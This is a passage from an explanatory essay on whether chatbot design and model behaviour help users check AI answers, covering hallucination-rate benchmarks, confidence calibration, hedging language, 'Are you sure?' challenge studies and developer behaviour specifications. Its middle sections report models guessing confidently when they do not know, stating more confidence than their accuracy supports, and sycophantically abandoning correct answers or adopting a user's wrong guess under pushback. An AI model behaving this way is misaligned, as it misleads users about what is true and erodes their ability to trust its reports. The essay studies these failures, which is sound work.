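| Design | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources added to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | −10 | +6 | 11 to 30 seconds more per question |
| Sources added to an explained answer (Kim and colleagues) | −6 | +2 | 13 to 23 seconds more per question |
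| Explanation added to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | +5 | +11 | Fewer follow-up questions |
| Excerpts instead of the full article (*To Believe or Not To Believe*) | −7 | −7 | Possible loss of context; saves 13 seconds |
| AI explanation instead of the full article (*To Believe or Not To Believe*) | +33 | +7 | Unearned trust in the AI; saves 20 seconds |
| One confidence score (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Less confidence in one's own answers |
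| Diagram with several scores (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Less outside checking and less confidence in one's own answers |
| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | About +6 | About +6 | A more cluttered answer |
| Highlighted doubtful passages (Bo, Wan and Anderson) | Fewer | Fewer | Lower trust and fewer clicks in Li and Aral's version |
| Deciding first, waiting or asking (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos) | Fewer in 2021, with mixed results since | Not established | More effort, and users dislike it |

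## How the model's own behaviour affects what users check

A chatbot's wording can show a user which claims need checking, regardless of any links or labels around the answer. When the woman who takes sertraline asks about ibuprofen, a helpful chatbot would separate what the manufacturer's leaflet advises from its own inference about her case. It would state that it doesn't have her medical history, and that the most important thing to check is whether the advice applies to someone who has had an ulcer. It could also mention that sources differ on when to add a stomach-protecting drug, and ask what she already believes about the risk.

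Most of the research concerns only one part of such a reply, whether the model admits what it doesn't know.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the term for how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the exact definition:

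hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out questions the model got right, so it is not the share of answers that are wrong. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100 percent.

The other published scores make the rate easier to interpret. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the missing figures can be calculated to within a point or two. The results below combine that page with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

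| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced, gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. It answered nine questions in ten in full, but a quarter of those answers were wrong, and users have to find out for themselves which ones. Argon gave no full answer to half the questions, so its users can tell which ones to look up elsewhere.

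Declining to answer can also mean giving fewer right answers. Carbon gave ten more right answers than Argon and between two and three more wrong ones, so it is the better model unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good. Opus gave seven more right answers than Carbon but about 13 more wrong ones, so it is better than Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about 60 percent as much harm as a right one does good, as might be the case with trivia questions.

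These figures are a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in daily use. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) filtered the questions in *AA-Omniscience* to be hard for leading models and had the models answer without tools such as web search. If a model knew 98 percent of the answers to easier questions and still had a hallucination rate of 50 percent, only about one answer in 100 would be wrong.

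Hallucination rates for OpenAI's models have both fallen and risen. In September, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On a revised set of questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 50 percent in October and its successor scored 59 percent in November. OpenAI's own figures are far lower because they come from a different measure, so readers need to know what each figure counts. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and, a few hours later, 2 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate.

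### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper on OpenAI's website, describes asking a model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is the best strategy, because even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

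Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining still scores zero. A model with a chance *q* of being right should then answer only when

*q* − *k*(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer about a medicine does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be at least 90 percent sure before answering. No single threshold suits both a film's release date and a drug interaction, so a model that never guesses would serve some users as badly as one that always guesses.

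### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model can also tell the user how likely its answer is to be right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to give a numerical confidence in their answers to questions about general knowledge, science, logic and reading. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence but were right 79 percent of the time.

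The models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a problem for users that the average doesn't show. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true probability from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34 percent confidence on average, but the true chance was under 10 percent.

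Something similar happens with people. The simplest explanation is that confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls too little when questions get harder, even in people who aren't vain. A confidence figure is therefore most misleading on hard questions, where users need it most.

Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual scores. On the life-expectancy task, five of these models averaged 53.5 percent confidence and scored 54.2 percent. Six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5 percent confidence and scored 52.8 percent. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be even better calibrated.

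But people seldom ask for a percentage, and the words models use by default are less informative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models favoured decisive answers over hedged ones, and an earlier experiment in which they reported about 94 percent confidence regardless of how good their explanations were. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies that found a mismatch between phrases like "I think" or "probably" and the confidence measurable inside the model. The word "may" in a chatbot's answer might therefore be a habit of style rather than a sign of uncertainty.

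### Whether readers take it as meant

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's explanations convey its uncertainty to readers. They calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The 301 participants read the model's explanations without seeing those numbers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

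The researchers compared the models' internal confidence with readers' confidence by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78 percent, and readers' confidence scored 59 to 60 percent. So the models' internal confidence contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but readers did not get most of it from the models' ordinary explanations.

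Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot adds paragraphs of caveats, the extra length may therefore reassure people more than the caveats worry them.

Readers trusted answers most when the model said "I am sure", less when it said "I am somewhat sure", and least when it said "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth. They selected these cases after the experiment, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, so the result is better evidence of what honest wording could achieve than of what current chatbots achieve.

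People's estimates improved when the model's wording matched its confidence, but the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not change. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. Those who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. Saying "I'm not sure" is most useful to someone who can then look up the answer.

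A smaller experiment suggests that detail in a message can help people judge an AI's work as much as an expression of doubt can. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read messages from a partner that had been told to place a puzzle piece and judged whether it had placed the right one, which it had done only 36 percent of the time. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the gap between ratings of right and wrong placements.

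| Message | Perceived correctness | Apparent confidence | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Described in detail | 67.3 | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Self-hedged | 61.5 | 56.6 | 8.8 |

The detailed messages sounded as confident as the generic ones, yet people were much better at judging them, presumably because they could compare a description with the instruction. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should be easier to judge if it reports what a leaflet advises than if it says only "usually fine". The "self-hedged" messages, which only 42 people saw, sounded as doubtful as the hedged ones but helped far less, so sounding unsure is evidently not enough if the doubt is in the wrong places.

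Developers could train models to choose better words for their uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", to match hedging phrases to a model's confidence. *U-Lens* (2026) notes that other choices also matter, such as whose perspective the doubt is expressed from and how much of the text it covers. When a long answer ends with "this may vary", the reader has to work out which parts "this" refers to.

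### "Are you sure?"

Users question nearly three in ten of the checkable answers they reply to, and many of them only express doubt. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the effect of an objection separately from the effect of any answer given with it. In some conversations, the user's second message only asked again, agreed or objected. In others, it also gave the right answer or a plausible wrong one.

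The models rarely corrected themselves unless they were given an answer. Tran tried several ways of correcting one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 81 trivia questions it had got wrong both at first and when asked again.

| What the user did next | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Kept asking, up to the fifth turn | 2 of 81 |
| Started a new chat | 0 of 81 |
| Offered the option of declining | 0 of 81 |
| Gave the right answer | 75–95%, depending on the wording |

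When given the option to decline, the model withdrew 94 percent of these wrong answers, but also 62 percent of comparable right ones. In repeat tests on four models, every method that left out the answer corrected fewer than 15 percent of such errors.

The chatbots people use now may do better. Tran's models are small and could not search the web, and one of the standard messages told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. But the objection "I think that's wrong", which carried no such instruction, also mostly failed to correct errors, and it led the models to change some right answers.

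Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four leading large models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and challenged their answers with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models gave up correct answers and others kept them, and their initial accuracy didn't explain the difference. *Who Flips?* (2026) likewise cites earlier research in which a single "Are you sure?" changed a substantial number of answers.

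Training seems to be one cause. Developers adjust models to produce replies that human raters prefer. Saadat and Nemzer describe a 2023 study by Anthropic researchers in which raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. The five assistants in that study wrongly admitted mistakes when users pushed back.

For an accurate chatbot, even occasional surrender can cancel the benefit of asking. Let *a* be the share of its answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers it corrects when the user expresses doubt, and *f* the share of right answers it abandons. Asking "Are you sure?" about everything improves accuracy only if

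(1 − *a*)*r* > *af*.

If 90 percent of a chatbot's answers are right and it corrects 15 percent of its errors, it must abandon fewer than 1.7 percent of its right answers for its overall accuracy to improve. The more accurate the chatbot is to begin with, the lower this limit is.

Users can also lead a model to make a mistake. Tran's models often switched from a right answer to a wrong one that the user had suggested, which fits the earlier finding that a user's wrong guess can sharply reduce the accuracy of AI search. This complicates the advice that a chatbot should ask users what they already think. The question may prompt them to think, but if they share a guess before the model has reached an answer, the model may agree with it.

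### Why the same system is a weak check

Confirmation of an answer is useful only if the source would probably not have confirmed a wrong one. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and when asked if it is sure, it confirms all 90 right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. After the user hears "yes, I'm sure", the answer still has a 9 percent chance of being wrong (9 in 99), compared with 10 percent before she asked. If an independent source confirms the same 90 right answers but only 2 of the wrong ones, an answer it confirms has about a 2 percent chance of being wrong (2 in 92).

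The model's stated confidence is not a reliable way for users to check its answers. In Tran's conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed the same or improved. A new chat removes the earlier conversation but leaves the parameters that produced the error.

A check is more independent when it adds new evidence to the conversation. When Tran added one retrieved sentence that contained the right answer, the models corrected 67 to 76 percent of their persistent errors. A sentence on the same subject that lacked the answer corrected at most 16 percent, and in the worst case it overturned 70 percent of the answers that had been right. So retrieval helps only if it finds a passage that contains the answer, and can do harm if it doesn't.

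The woman with the sore back would therefore learn little by asking the chatbot "Are you sure?". She would do better to paste in the leaflet's paragraph on stomach bleeding, or to ask the chatbot to find the leaflet and quote its advice for people who have had ulcers. She can then check the quote herself against the original page.

### What developers say they aim at

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also wants Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites and to volunteer information the user would want. It wants Claude to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions, partly because a model that talks to so many people could make their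 views more alike.

Anthropic accepts reliance on AI that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. It also writes that trust in an AI should depend on how reliable the AI is, which is close to what researchers mean by calibrated reliance.

OpenAI's Model Spec is more explicit about guessing. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Revisions in 2025 advised models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. They also told models to describe significant views fairly on contested questions, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question.

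Researchers have tested several of these aims. OpenAI's ranking puts any wrong answer below no answer, so Astra's 59 percent looks like a failure. Claude Opus 5.5's 50 percent also looks like a failure by Anthropic's standard of calibration. But OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is, so it doesn't determine how sure a model must be before it answers. The "Are you sure?" tests give evidence on whether models keep to the facts under pressure, and the citation audits give evidence on how they handle sources.

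Encouraging independent thinking is the aim with the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's own study of Claude conversations looked for signs that users were handing over their judgment. To support the aim, a study would instead need to find that people who use a model trained to encourage independent thought later reason better, or at least differ more from one another, than people who use a model without that training.

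### Should a chatbot push people to check?

One view is that developers should work on accuracy rather than try to change how users behave. The weakness of current warnings supports this view. Michael and colleagues quote ChatGPT's standing notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", which is the same under a film's release date and a drug dose. Because the notice accompanies every answer, it doesn't help users work out which ones to check, and they have good reason to stop reading it.

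A selective warning helps the user see which answers are likely to be worth checking. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are wrong, and the model flags 10 answers, including 3 of the 5 wrong ones. Then 30 percent of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with about 2 percent of the rest, so the user can check the ten flagged answers and skip the others.

Improving accuracy alone usually reduces the number of errors people accept, even though they probably grow more careless as a system improves. If 10 percent of answers are wrong and a user accepts 40 percent of the wrong ones, she accepts four errors per 100 answers. If the error rate drops to 2 percent and she stops checking altogether, she accepts two. In the experiments with planted errors, people accepted at least about a third of wrong answers, so a model that made less than a third as many mistakes would leave such users with fewer false beliefs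 even if they stopped checking entirely.

That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but people who trust a chatbot more may bring it more serious questions. In this example, the benefit disappears if the average accepted error does twice as much harm. The mistakes that remain in a very good model may also be the hardest to notice.

Some people don't want a chatbot to push them to check its answers. An adult who is content to let a chatbot choose a hotel or summarise a tax rule has decided how to use her own time, much as she would by hiring an accountant, and a chatbot that keeps telling her to do her own research is tiresome and disrespectful. That is a good reason not to lecture her or withhold answers, but a poor reason not to tell her which claim is doubtful, because she can't sensibly decide what to delegate without knowing where the chatbot is likely to fail.

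The woman with the sore back also can't accept a risk on her sister's behalf. If she asks the model to write a message to her sister, it can include a sentence about ulcers. She can delete that sentence, but if she keeps it, her sister has a chance to ask a pharmacist.
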